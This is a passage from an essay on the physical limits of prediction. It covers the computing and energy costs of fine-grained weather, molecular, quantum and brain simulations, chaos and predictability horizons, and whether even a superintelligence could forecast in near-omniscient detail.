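Geoffroy and Saint-Martin note that the smallest feature a model represents properly is 4 to 10 times as wide as its grid spacing, so a storm must be at least 5 km wide for ICON to represent it properly on a 1.25 km grid. They also cite an estimate that roughly half the energy of rising and sinking air lies in motions too small for a grid of 1 to 2 km. In their model, a parameterization of storm clouds still improved the simulated average climate at a grid spacing of 2.6 km.

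### From kilometres to millimetres

The motion of air continues at much smaller scales. Large eddies break into smaller ones until friction between layers of air turns the motion into heat. The size of the smallest eddies is roughly

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

where ν measures how viscous the air is and ε is the rate at which a kilogram of air turns motion into heat. With ν at 1.5 × 10^−5 square metres per second and ε at a typical 10^−3 watts per kilogram, η comes to 1.4 millimetres. A simulation that uses no parameterization for turbulence needs a spacing close to η. Engineers do simulate small flows this way, but *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) puts the range of sizes in the atmosphere at more than nine orders of magnitude.

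In *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics*, DeWitt (2026) calculates that each cell in a planned generation of climate models would be 3 km wide and 200 metres high and contain about 10^18 circulations a millimetre across. A parameterization would have to predict their combined effect from the cell's averages.

The ICON run provides a baseline for estimating how much power finer grids would need. JUPITER draws 15.8 megawatts on the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so 85% of it draws about 13.4 megawatts. ICON ran 145.7 times faster than real time, so a run that only kept pace with the weather would need about 92 kilowatts. The table multiplies that figure by the extra computation each finer grid requires, assuming JUPITER's present efficiency. For comparison, the world's electricity supply averages about 3.4 terawatts, and the Sun gives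 off 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

| Spacing | What becomes finer | Extra work | Doublings | Power needed to keep pace with real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | Horizontal grid and time step | 10^9 | 30 | 92 terawatts, 27 times the world's electricity |
| 1.25 m | Layers as well | 10^12 | 40 | 92,000 terawatts, about half the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 1.25 mm | Layers as well | 10^24 | 80 | 9 × 10^28 watts, 240 times the Sun's output |

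These figures are rough, and two of the approximations behind them make them too high. ICON simulated 32.7 days per day on 2,048 processors, more than twice as much per processor as in the larger run. Its layers are also closer together than its columns in most of the lower atmosphere, so their spacing has to shrink less. Correcting for both might remove two or three doublings from the 80.

But a forecast must run faster than the weather to be useful. To finish a ten-day forecast in one day, the computer must simulate the weather ten times faster than real time, which takes more than three further doublings of computing power.

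Better chips would make the least demanding simulation in the table feasible. If ordinary chips gain the six or so doublings of efficiency they probably have left, a real-time run with a metre-scale horizontal grid would use about 40% of the world's electricity supply. With finer layers, it would still use about 400 times that supply, and the millimetre grid would need about four times the Sun's total power output.

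How long this would take depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. RealClimate assumed in 2022 that the effective computing power available to climate modellers grows tenfold per decade. At that pace, modellers could run a metre-scale grid as fast as ICON runs today in 90 to 120 years, and a millimetre grid in 240. If they could match the AI industry's recent pace of one doubling every nine months, the metre-scale grid would take 22 to 30 years and the millimetre grid 60. But Klocke and colleagues report that memory access limits their program's speed, so it may follow the HPCG benchmark, whose record has been doubling about every twelve years. At that rate, the thirty doublings needed for the low end of the metre-scale estimate would take about 360 years.

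Memory is also an obstacle, though a smaller one. Each halving of the grid spacing multiplies the memory needed by four or eight, because the shorter time step takes no extra storage. The files that record ICON's complete state at one moment total about 17.5 terabytes. With a horizontal grid spacing of 1.25 metres, they would fill the memory of about 1,300 machines like LineShine. With a spacing of one millimetre, storing just the temperature of the lowest 10 km of air would take about 4 × 10^28 bytes, or the memory of three trillion LineShines.

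Forecasters don't need a millimetre grid to predict many large-scale quantities, because each halving of the grid spacing changes the answer less than the one before. In a series of ICON runs, for example, refining the grid from 40 km to 20 km changed the simulated amount of sunlight the Earth reflects by about 10 watts per square metre, and refining it from 5 km to 2.5 km changed it by about 4. Someone who wants the average climate can stop at a spacing where the changes become small. That spacing is too coarse to predict when a particular gust will hit a particular window, which near-omniscience on the middle reading also requires.

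### Following every molecule

On the strong reading, even a millimetre grid is far too coarse. The standard way to follow individual atoms is molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the force on each atom from its neighbours, moves every atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. A hydrogen atom bound to an oxygen atom vibrates once in about 10 femtoseconds (10^−14 seconds), so the program must take steps of one or two femtoseconds to follow it. Simulating one second therefore takes up to 10^15 steps.

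Researchers have set records for size and duration in separate runs. In 2019 a German team simulated about 20 trillion atoms, of the simplest kind and only briefly. As liquid water, that many atoms would fill a cube about six thousandths of a millimetre wide, smaller than most human cells. The New York laboratory D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose machine, Anton, that by 2010 had simulated a millisecond of one small protein's motion in water. That system had fewer than 20,000 atoms. The laboratory's latest machine can simulate more than 100 microseconds a day for a system of similar size.

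The air alone in a room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10^27 molecules, which is about 46 doublings beyond the German record.

A bigger computer could in principle handle more atoms by giving each processor its own small region. It can't speed up the sequence of steps in the same way, because each step starts from the result of the last. An ordinary processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Even a processor that finished a whole one-femtosecond time step on every tick, which is thousands of times faster than Anton, would take about six days to simulate one second. Fixing the fastest vibrations in place allows steps of up to about five femtoseconds, which would cut the time to a little over a day.

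For the strong reading, the delay is a worse problem than the expense, because a molecular forecast of the next second would arrive at least a day late however much its owner spent on hardware of this type. A program can partly reduce the delay for air, whose molecules fly freely for about a tenth of a nanosecond between collisions, by jumping from one collision to the next. Molecules in water, or in the body of a person in the room, touch all the time, so the program has no such gaps to skip.

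### Exact quantum simulation

Molecular dynamics is already an approximation. It treats atoms as small balls with fixed rules for how they attract and repel, while real atoms obey quantum mechanics. Memory is usually the first limit on an exact simulation.

Describing a particle that has two states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down, takes two numbers, one for each state. Two such particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and quantum mechanics assigns a separate number to each. In general, *n* such particles need 2^*n* numbers, so each additional particle doubles the memory needed.

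At 16 bytes per number, 50 particles need 18 petabytes, more than three times what JUPITER has. SecurityInformed (2025), a trade publication, reports that JUPITER has simulated a quantum computer with 50 qubits, which are two-state units like these particles. The Jülich team fit the simulation in memory by compressing the numbers. A machine with a thousand times the memory could handle 60 particles. For 300 particles, the list would have more numbers than the observable universe has atoms.

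Exponential growth in computing power therefore buys very little here. If memory doubles every two years, physicists can add one particle every two years.

Chemists usually avoid the list. Their most common method, density functional theory, replaces it with the density of electrons at each point in space, which needs only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The density in principle determines the lowest-energy state exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula that relates the two. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for most molecules and badly for some materials, especially those in which electrons strongly affect each other's movements. The computing time of the standard version grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the time by eight. Simulations that use density functional theory to calculate how atoms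 move typically cover a few hundred atoms for some trillionths of a second.

Ordinary computers may be unable to approximate some quantum behaviour efficiently. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, who found that the difficulty of simulating an effect that electrons show in strong magnetic fields grows exponentially. The result concerns an unusual state of matter, so it is weak evidence that everyday systems such as traffic are hard to simulate.

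Quantum computers would remove the doubling. A quantum computer can represent 50 two-state particles with 50 qubits, and 300 with 300, plus a large overhead for correcting errors. This could matter a great deal for chemistry and materials science, but it would help much less with near-omniscient prediction. Representing everything in a room would still take at least one qubit for each two-state particle, or more than 10^27 qubits. The operator would have to load the room's actual state into the machine, which would then have to work through the simulated time in sequence. Measuring the result gives one possible outcome at random, so the operator would have to repeat the run many times to learn the odds. There is also little reason to expect a large gain in weather prediction, which is difficult because of the number of eddies and hardly at all because of quantum mechanics.

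### Cells and brains

Predicting people from their molecules would require simulating living matter, and researchers who do this always give up either detail or size. The most complete simulations of a cell are of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. In 2025 Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois reported a model of its whole cycle of growth and division, which lasts about 105 minutes. The model includes the cell's genes, proteins and chemical reactions, but not individual atoms. It treats proteins as featureless particles that hop between points on a lattice, and it tracks small molecules only as overall concentrations. Its reaction rates come from experiments, some of them on other species.

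In 2023, a Dutch-led group modeled the same bacterium in much finer detail. Their model uses 561 million beads, each standing for several atoms, to represent more than six billion atoms. They built it as a starting point for molecular dynamics, and it has no chemical reactions, so the simulated cell can't eat, grow or divide. Even if a computer could simulate six billion atoms as fast as Anton's successor simulates a small protein, 105 minutes of the cell's life would take about 170,000 years.

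A human body has tens of trillions of cells, nearly all of them far larger than this one. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) estimates that the chemistry in one person's cells processes about as much information as all the electronic computers on Earth. This estimate depends on what counts as processing in a cell, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It also assumes that a computer could simulate each chemical event with a single operation, when it would need far more.

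Brain simulations leave out most of this chemistry. In 2024 researchers modelled a fruit fly's brain using wiring that other teams had traced from a real fly. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Each neuron only adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. That was enough to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The model has no hormones, no electrical connections between neurons and no learning.

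In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, that ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. These neurons have branches that carry electrical signals. But the team assembled the wiring from databases about many mice, so the simulation describes a typical cortex rather than that of any particular mouse. It also leaves out learning and the chemicals that change a brain's overall state, for instance between sleep and waking.

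Researchers in Jülich estimated around the same time that JUPITER could hold a network the size of the human cortex, with some 20 billion simple neurons. If so, computers are nearly large enough for models this simple. The models still lack the strength of each connection in a particular person's brain, which no instrument can measure in a living human. We also don't know how much of the omitted chemistry affects what a person does next. If most of it averages out, today's computers are roughly powerful enough to simulate a brain, but otherwise the computing power required rises towards that needed to simulate the molecules.

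### Vazza's estimate for the whole Earth

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza tried to work out how much energy a simulation of the Earth would need, regardless of the technology used. He was testing the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer program, but his numbers apply equally to any attempt to predict the planet particle by particle.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a region of radius R that contains energy E, the limit is

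I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For the Earth, with its whole mass counted as energy, this gives 9.8 × 10^74 bits. Vazza then charges Landauer's minimum for each bit, and assumes that the computer runs at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. The total is about 2.5 × 10^52 joules. To obtain that much, somebody would have to convert a good part of a large star cluster into pure energy, and each time step would cost about as much again.

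He also considers a less demanding simulation that only has to agree with every experiment people have done. The finest detail anyone has probed throughout the planet comes from high-energy neutrinos, which pass straight through it and have a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10^−23 metres. Describing the Earth at that resolution takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits. Writing them down once takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage.

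Running the simulation is the harder part. A neutrino crosses its own wavelength in 4 × 10^−32 seconds, so Vazza uses that as the time step. Even on a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics allows, one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds, or about 1.3 million to 100 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which is a conversion error.) If the time step could be as long as 10^−20 seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured, each simulated second would take between 40 seconds and about three hours. The power required would then be comparable to that of colliding galaxy clusters or the brightest quasars.

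The weakest assumption is the amount of information. Vazza's formula gives the most that a region could hold before it collapsed into a black hole, and the Earth holds far less. He concedes that fewer bits might describe how a system evolves, but thinks it implausible that the total could fall by several orders of magnitude. For ordinary matter, it can fall much further. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and at roughly ten bits per atom to describe its position and motion, the total is 10^51 bits. This is 24 orders of magnitude below his figure for the full-detail Earth, and happens to be close to his figure for the less detailed one.

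The strong reading still fails after the correction. Writing 10^51 bits at 2.7 kelvin takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in one minute. If the program rewrites them all at every femtosecond step, one simulated second takes about two billion years of the Sun's output. The atmosphere has about a millionth as many molecules as the Earth has atoms, so simulating only the atmosphere for one second would still take about two thousand years of that output. A reversible computer could in principle avoid most of this energy use, but Vazza points out that any real computer must erase some information to correct its errors.

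Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza in a commentary in the journal that had published his paper, and summarised their case in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that his calculations are probably right, but point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the simulation hypothesis famous in 2003, had already called a full simulation of the universe infeasible. Bostrom's argument requires only that the simulated people notice nothing odd. The program can leave the inside of the Earth blank and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, a preprint that approaches Vazza's question from biology, likewise proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them. Vazza (2026)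 stood by his result.

The objection looks sound as a defence of Bostrom, but only part of it applies to forecasting. A simulated world only has to be believable, so if the program invents a storm over Madrid, the simulated residents will suspect nothing. A forecaster has to predict the storm that will actually happen, on the right day, and can't make up the unobserved air over the Atlantic from which it will develop. The forecaster can still leave out whatever doesn't affect the answer, such as the centre of the Earth when predicting this week's rain. On the strong reading, even the centre of the Earth has to be included, because someone may ask about it.

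## How errors in the starting data grow

A forecast of real weather needs a measured starting state. Describing each of the 10^27 or so air molecules in a room of 50 cubic metres takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. If ten billion sensors each took a million readings a second, recording every number once would take about 19,000 years. The forecast needs all the numbers for the same instant, but a molecule of air hits another about every tenth of a nanosecond, so the first readings would be out of date long before the last were taken. Storing the numbers would take the memory of nearly four trillion LineShines.

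Averages are much easier to store. If the forecaster divides the room into cubes a millimetre wide and records the average temperature, pressure and three components of wind in each, that makes 250 billion numbers, which fit on an ordinary hard disk. Someone would still have to measure all 50 billion cubes without the instruments blocking the air. The averages also leave out the random motion of the individual molecules, which we feel as heat. Each cube holds about 2 × 10^16 molecules flying in all directions. Their velocities don't quite cancel, so the wind in the cube varies at random by about two micrometres per second, and the forecaster couldn't predict this variation from the recorded averages.

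Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can measure the molecules themselves. The uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum (mass times velocity) can't be less than ħ/2. Locating a nitrogen molecule to within a tenth of a nanometre therefore leaves its velocity uncertain by at least 11 metres per second. By its next collision, the molecule, which is less than 0.4 nanometres wide, could be more than a nanometre off course. Measuring position less precisely allows a more exact velocity, but even the best compromise leaves an error of about half a nanometre at the next collision, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss.

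On the strong reading, then, a forecast of the air in a room can only give probabilities after about one collision per molecule, no matter how good the instruments are. Wentworth's exception for quantum noise covers this, but the exception then covers nearly everything an air molecule does.

### The horizon formula

Small errors are often harmless. If a clock is a minute slow today and keeps good time, it will be a minute slow next month. Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors grow exponentially instead. If δ is the error in the starting state, the error after a time t is roughly

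δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user will accept. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, T is the predictability horizon, the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess based on past averages. The error doubling time is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

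Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, even large improvements in measurement extend it only modestly. Dividing δ by a thousand adds ln(1000)/λ to the horizon, or about ten doubling times. Suppose the error in an object's position doubles every day and the forecaster can accept an error of 10 km. An instrument that locates the object to within 10 metres allows a ten-day forecast. One that is a thousand times more precise, locating it to within a centimetre, allows twenty days. A fifty-day forecast would require locating the object to within 9 picometres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom.

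So if sensors became twice as accurate every two years, the horizon would grow by one error doubling time every two years. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns" and suspect that they explain why weather forecasts have improved steadily while the computers behind them improved exponentially. They also say that the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, has nine significant digits, but the best optical clocks are accurate to about eighteen. Even eighteen digits allow only about 60 doublings before an error is as large as the quantity itself, and nine digits allow about 30.

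Small errors grow very quickly in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculated that when a ball bounces between round bumpers with a radius of 2 cm, spaced about 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error in its path by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, so the ball could miss a bumper it was predicted to hit in the middle.

The formula treats λ as a constant, but in practice it varies. Three bodies moving under each other's gravity, for example, alternate between regular and chaotic motion, according to *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), so λ has to be an average. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) describes three bodies with λ = 0.1681 per unit of the model's time. Its starting error is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, below which position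 may have no physical meaning. That is 1.8 × 10^−56 of the width of the Milky Way. By the formula, this error grows to the size of the whole system after about 760 time units. An error of 10^−16, typical of rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, does so after about 220, so measuring forty orders of magnitude more accurately makes the forecast only about three and a half times longer.

### Lorenz's stricter limit

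According to the horizon formula, a forecaster can predict arbitrarily far ahead by making δ small enough. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this isn't possible for some fluids. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

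Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz's 1969 argument differs from the three-equation model of chaos that made him famous in 1963, which follows the ordinary formula. The 1969 argument depends on motion at many sizes, such as a cyclone, the clouds in it and the eddies in those clouds. Lorenz noted in a 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Errors also spread from smaller motions to larger ones, so a mistake about an eddy becomes a mistake about its cloud and later about the cyclone.

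Palmer imagines a weather model that gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the grid spacing lets it follow smaller eddies, but errors in those eddies grow faster. If errors grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving extends good forecasts by 3.5 days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so the forecast range never passes fourteen days.

For turbulence, the ratio comes from physics. Large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at the same rate, ε, at which friction finally turns it into heat. An eddy of size ℓ and speed u passes on energy at a rate of about u³/ℓ, so u is about (εℓ)^(1/3). The time it takes to turn over, ℓ/u, is then

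τ = ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3)

An eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. If an error needs about one turnover to spread from each size of eddy to the next size up, the time it takes to reach the largest eddies is the sum

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7

in units of the largest eddy's turnover time. Measuring only the largest eddies gives 1. Ten halvings, which make the data a thousand times finer, give 2.69, and all the halvings after that together add less than 0.02.

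The sum converges only if smaller eddies turn over faster. That depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how a fluid's energy of motion is divided among sizes. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given length, the turnover time of an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^((3−p)/2). The sum is finite for any p below 3, including the p = 5/3 of the turbulence just described. If p is 3, eddies of every size turn over equally fast, so each halving of eddy size adds as much time as the last and the sum grows without limit.

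*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains why this matters. Critics objected that Lorenz had used equations for a two-dimensional fluid and assumed p = 5/3 at the size of whole weather systems, where theory and observation favour 3. But aircraft measurements put p close to 5/3 at sizes below a few hundred kilometres, so the sum still converges, although Lorenz's figure for the total needs correcting. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate, and that his first estimates came from very crude models.

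Below the size of the smallest eddies, about a millimetre, the ordinary formula applies again and the forecast horizon can in principle grow without limit. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have the limit Lorenz proposed. The answer matters little in practice to a forecaster. The smallest eddies turn over in about a tenth of a second, so a further thousandfold improvement in the data would add only seconds to the horizon.

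Errors in large features may hurt forecasts more than missing eddies do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied groups of simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest errors in the starting states were at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that such errors may often be what limits regional weather forecasts. In that case, better measurements of large features would improve forecasts, but they would not extend Lorenz's limit.

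### Heat alone may be enough

Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether the random motion of molecules could set off this spread of errors even if instruments were perfect. The strength of turbulence depends on the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's speed and size with its viscosity. This number is about 230 million for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, but the best suitable simulations of the full equations reach only about 500, so the team used a simpler "shell model". It represents eddies at a series of sizes, each half the one before, with a single complex number for each size. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the thermal noise.

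The runs first drifted apart at the smallest sizes, and the differences then spread to larger ones. For swirls wider than about 10 cm, the time until the runs disagreed completely was 3.4 times the swirl's turnover time. With the paper's values for air near the ground, a swirl 10 cm wide becomes unpredictable after about two seconds, one 10 metres wide after about 46 seconds and one a kilometre wide after about 17 minutes.

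Changing the strength of the noise did not change these times. By a rough estimate in the paper, noise would lose its effect only if it were weaker than about e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For air near the ground, this threshold is around 10^−6500, while thermal noise has a strength of about 10^−39 in comparable units. No improvement in sensors or computers could reduce thermal noise to that threshold.

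The shell model leaves out a great deal, and Bandak and colleagues chose starting states that already contained motion at every size. They say their result still needs to be confirmed for the full equations. If it holds, heat alone would rule out a definite forecast of a particular gust an hour ahead, and the middle reading requires such forecasts.

### Billiard balls, black holes and planets

Chaos limits forecasts of some systems to seconds and of others to millions of years. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry calculated how soon a bystander's gravity would spoil a forecast of colliding billiard balls. Nassim Taleb made the result famous in *The Black Swan*. In his version, retold in Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007), the ninth impact depends on the pull of someone standing by the table, and the fifty-sixth depends on every particle in the universe. Gizmodo's *The physical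 limit of trick shots in billiards* gives a figure of six or seven collisions for the bystander and about 60 for colliding molecules disturbed by a single electron, so Taleb's figure of fifty-six probably also describes molecules.

The physicist Rhett Allain couldn't reproduce the effect. In *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, he simulated a chain of nine balls and added a 68 kg person 4 cm from the cue ball. The last ball moved by 0.019 millimetres and still got hit. He wondered whether Berry had been wrong.

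The spacing of the balls could explain the disagreement. *A primer on chaos* shows that a nearly head-on collision multiplies an error in direction by about L/2R, where L is the distance between balls and R is their radius. For standard balls, the factor is 3.5 if they are 20 cm apart, as in Allain's first shot, and 17.5 if they are a metre apart. The gravitational pull of someone standing a metre to the side of a ball rolling at a metre per second turns it by less than five billionths of a radian over a metre. That error grows enough to make a ball miss after about six collisions if the balls are a metre apart, but only after about sixteen if they are 20 cm apart, so the effect would be barely noticeable with Allain's nine balls.

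Three black holes form a simpler system than a billiard table, but some trios are much harder to predict. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 trios of equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. Usually one body eventually escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. They then ran each simulation backwards. Newton's laws work the same forwards and backwards in time, so a correct calculation must return the three bodies to their starting positions.

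At roughly the accuracy of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, about half the trios failed to return. More accurate calculations reduced that share, but very slowly. It is about 1.4 × ε^0.029, where ε is the relative accuracy (a numerical tolerance, not the energy rate above), so a thousandfold improvement cuts it by less than a fifth. Boekholt and colleagues applied this formula to trios of black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. Up to 5% of such trios would stay unpredictable even if someone knew their positions to within a Planck length. For positions known to ten digits, the formula gives about 70%. These figures are for trios with no overall rotation and could differ for others.

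However, *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) found regions of starting positions where a small error never becomes a large one. These regions were mixed in with chaotic ones at every scale it simulated. The closest starting points it compared were 1/320 of a Planck length apart. A forecaster whose three bodies start well inside one of the larger regular regions could predict what happens to them from measurements of ordinary precision.

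Saturn's moon Hyperion, a potato-shaped rock about 280 km across, tumbles chaotically. Errors in predicting its tumbling grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 days. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, estimated when quantum mechanics would start to matter for such a large object, using the same kind of logarithm as the horizon formula. Hyperion's angular momentum is about 10^58 times Planck's constant, so the estimate is 100 days times the natural logarithm of 10^58, or only about 37 years.

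Berry thinks it is misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum randomness. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum effects would eventually suppress its chaotic tumbling. Sunlight prevents this because a single photon is enough to destroy the delicate quantum state. His point doesn't help forecasters much, since the photons that keep Hyperion chaotic arrive unpredictably.

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e. Boekholt and colleagues write that we can predict the solar system for only a few million years. That looks cautious, because by the horizon formula an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the distance to the Sun. Laplace's confidence in prediction came from astronomy, and the chaos in the planets' orbits is among the slowest known.

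| System | Time for an error to double | Gain from data a thousand times better |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | Less than half a bounce | About 4 bounces |
| Billiard balls a metre apart | About a quarter of a collision | 2 or 3 collisions |
| Kilometre-wide swirls near the ground | Shorter for smaller errors | Practically nothing |
| Hyperion's tumbling | About 70 days | Almost 2 years |
| Planets | About 3.5 million years | About 35 million years |

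### What chaos means for a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling". They imagine a machine with unlimited intelligence and computing power that must obey the laws of physics. Its instruments have finite precision, its theories may fail where nobody has tested them, and outside forces disturb whatever it studies. It can reduce some of these errors but can't eliminate those caused by heat or quantum uncertainty. Once chaos has magnified those errors to a visible size, more intelligence doesn't improve the forecast.

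Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. In simulations by Boekholt and colleagues, for example, calculations with tolerances of 10^−6 and 10^−70 often disagreed about how long a particular three-body system would last, but their overall distributions of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable. Estimating the odds can therefore take little computation even when the outcome is impossible to predict. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some systems can't be predicted either, because they change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started. They suspect that chaos also makes parts of human behaviour unpredictable, though AI Impacts, which published their post, found in a review that the evidence was less clear than it had hoped.

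Most of the critics accepted that chaos limits prediction but denied that it limits power. Heninger had concluded from his calculation that there is a limit to how skilled anyone can be at pinball. A commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that this doesn't follow, because the calculation doesn't include a player. Another, under Heninger and Johnson's post, observed that experts avoid the chaotic part of the table by keeping the ball where they can control it. Others suggested asking a well-behaved machine for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. People already make such plans when they build a roof without knowing when it will rain.

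*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, and yet they do. The post also notes that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, which has one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough makes it stand upright. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson went further and said chaotic systems can be steered, since a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later. Another commenter replied that steering requires knowing the system's state very accurately and continually correcting it. A rival who is also pushing the system can undo the work.

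Chaos may not protect us from a superintelligence, which could control some chaotic systems or choose plans that need no forecast. But neither approach makes near-omniscient prediction possible. An engineer who holds a pendulum upright by shaking its pivot knows where it will be, but she still can't say where it would have gone by itself. Nobody can hold the air over Madrid in place. Choosing plans that need no forecast is a sensible way to deal with ignorance about the future, but it doesn't reduce that ignorance.

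### Wentworth's later view

Wentworth has since made much the same point about chaos himself. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* describes a gas as tiny billiard balls in a box. As the balls collide, where they end up depends on more and more decimal places of their starting positions, eventually more than any instrument can measure. After a while the forecaster knows almost nothing about the gas except quantities that collisions don't change, such as its total energy. Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist.

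He illustrates this with a rule, picked at random from all possible ones, that turns a million bits, each 0 or 1, into a single bit. A person who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits has only about 1/2^50 of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all rules behave like this, so outcomes that a forecaster can predict from incomplete data are the exception.

Another of his posts, *The Telephone Theorem*, applies the idea to long-term forecasts of a box of gas. Chaos quickly amplifies quantum uncertainty, until only quantities such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume carry information about the gas's later state. *A primer on chaos* adds that sometimes even the energy is uncertain. If a billiard table has a pressure pad that releases more balls when hit, the final energy depends on whether a ball reaches the pad, and a forecaster can give only the odds.

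None of this strictly contradicts *Alignment as Translation*, but it greatly widens the exception for quantum noise. For a gas, the advantage Wentworth expected from modelling the lowest level directly disappears almost at once, after which a thermometer and a pressure gauge predict its behaviour as well as a record of every molecule would. His limit then supports only the weak reading. Forecasters of a sealed box of gas have already reached that limit using nineteenth-century instruments and simple arithmetic.

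A city differs from a box of gas because it contains things, such as buildings, genes and debts, that aren't strictly conserved but change slowly enough to carry information for years. *A primer on chaos* treats extending the argument to systems like cities as an open problem, so it is unclear how much of a city's future a forecaster could predict from these slow-changing quantities.

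## Weather forecasting as a test of the claim

Meteorologists have used computers to predict the weather since the 1950s. Among systems this complicated, weather offers the fairest test of what cheap computing and data can do. Physicists already knew the main equations in the nineteenth century, and satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the clock. Forecasters publish their predictions before the event and can measure their errors within days. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physics-based models every day. Weather also avoids two of the difficulties on the list of premises, because it doesn't make choices or react to forecasts.

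### How a forecast is made

A forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called an analysis. A modern global model divides the atmosphere into hundreds of millions of cells, and instruments sample only a small share of them at any moment. To fill the gaps, forecasters start with what the model predicted a few hours earlier for the present, which is usually close, and correct it with new observations. This process is called data assimilation.

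The simplest case is a single temperature. Suppose the previous forecast gives 15°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 17°C with a typical error of half a degree. If the two errors are unrelated, the best estimate is

x = f + K(y − f), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²)

where f is the forecast, y the reading, and σ_f and σ_y their typical errors. K comes to 0.8, so the estimate is 16.6°C. Its typical error is 0.45 degrees, slightly smaller than the thermometer's, so even a mediocre forecast adds something to a good measurement.

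A weather centre does this for the whole globe at once. A warm reading in Madrid raises the estimated temperature of the surrounding countryside and changes the estimated pressure and wind to match. In a common method called 4D-Var, a program searches for the starting state from which the model would best reproduce all the measurements of the past several hours. This work takes time, and *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest available global analysis is between 6 and 12 hours old.

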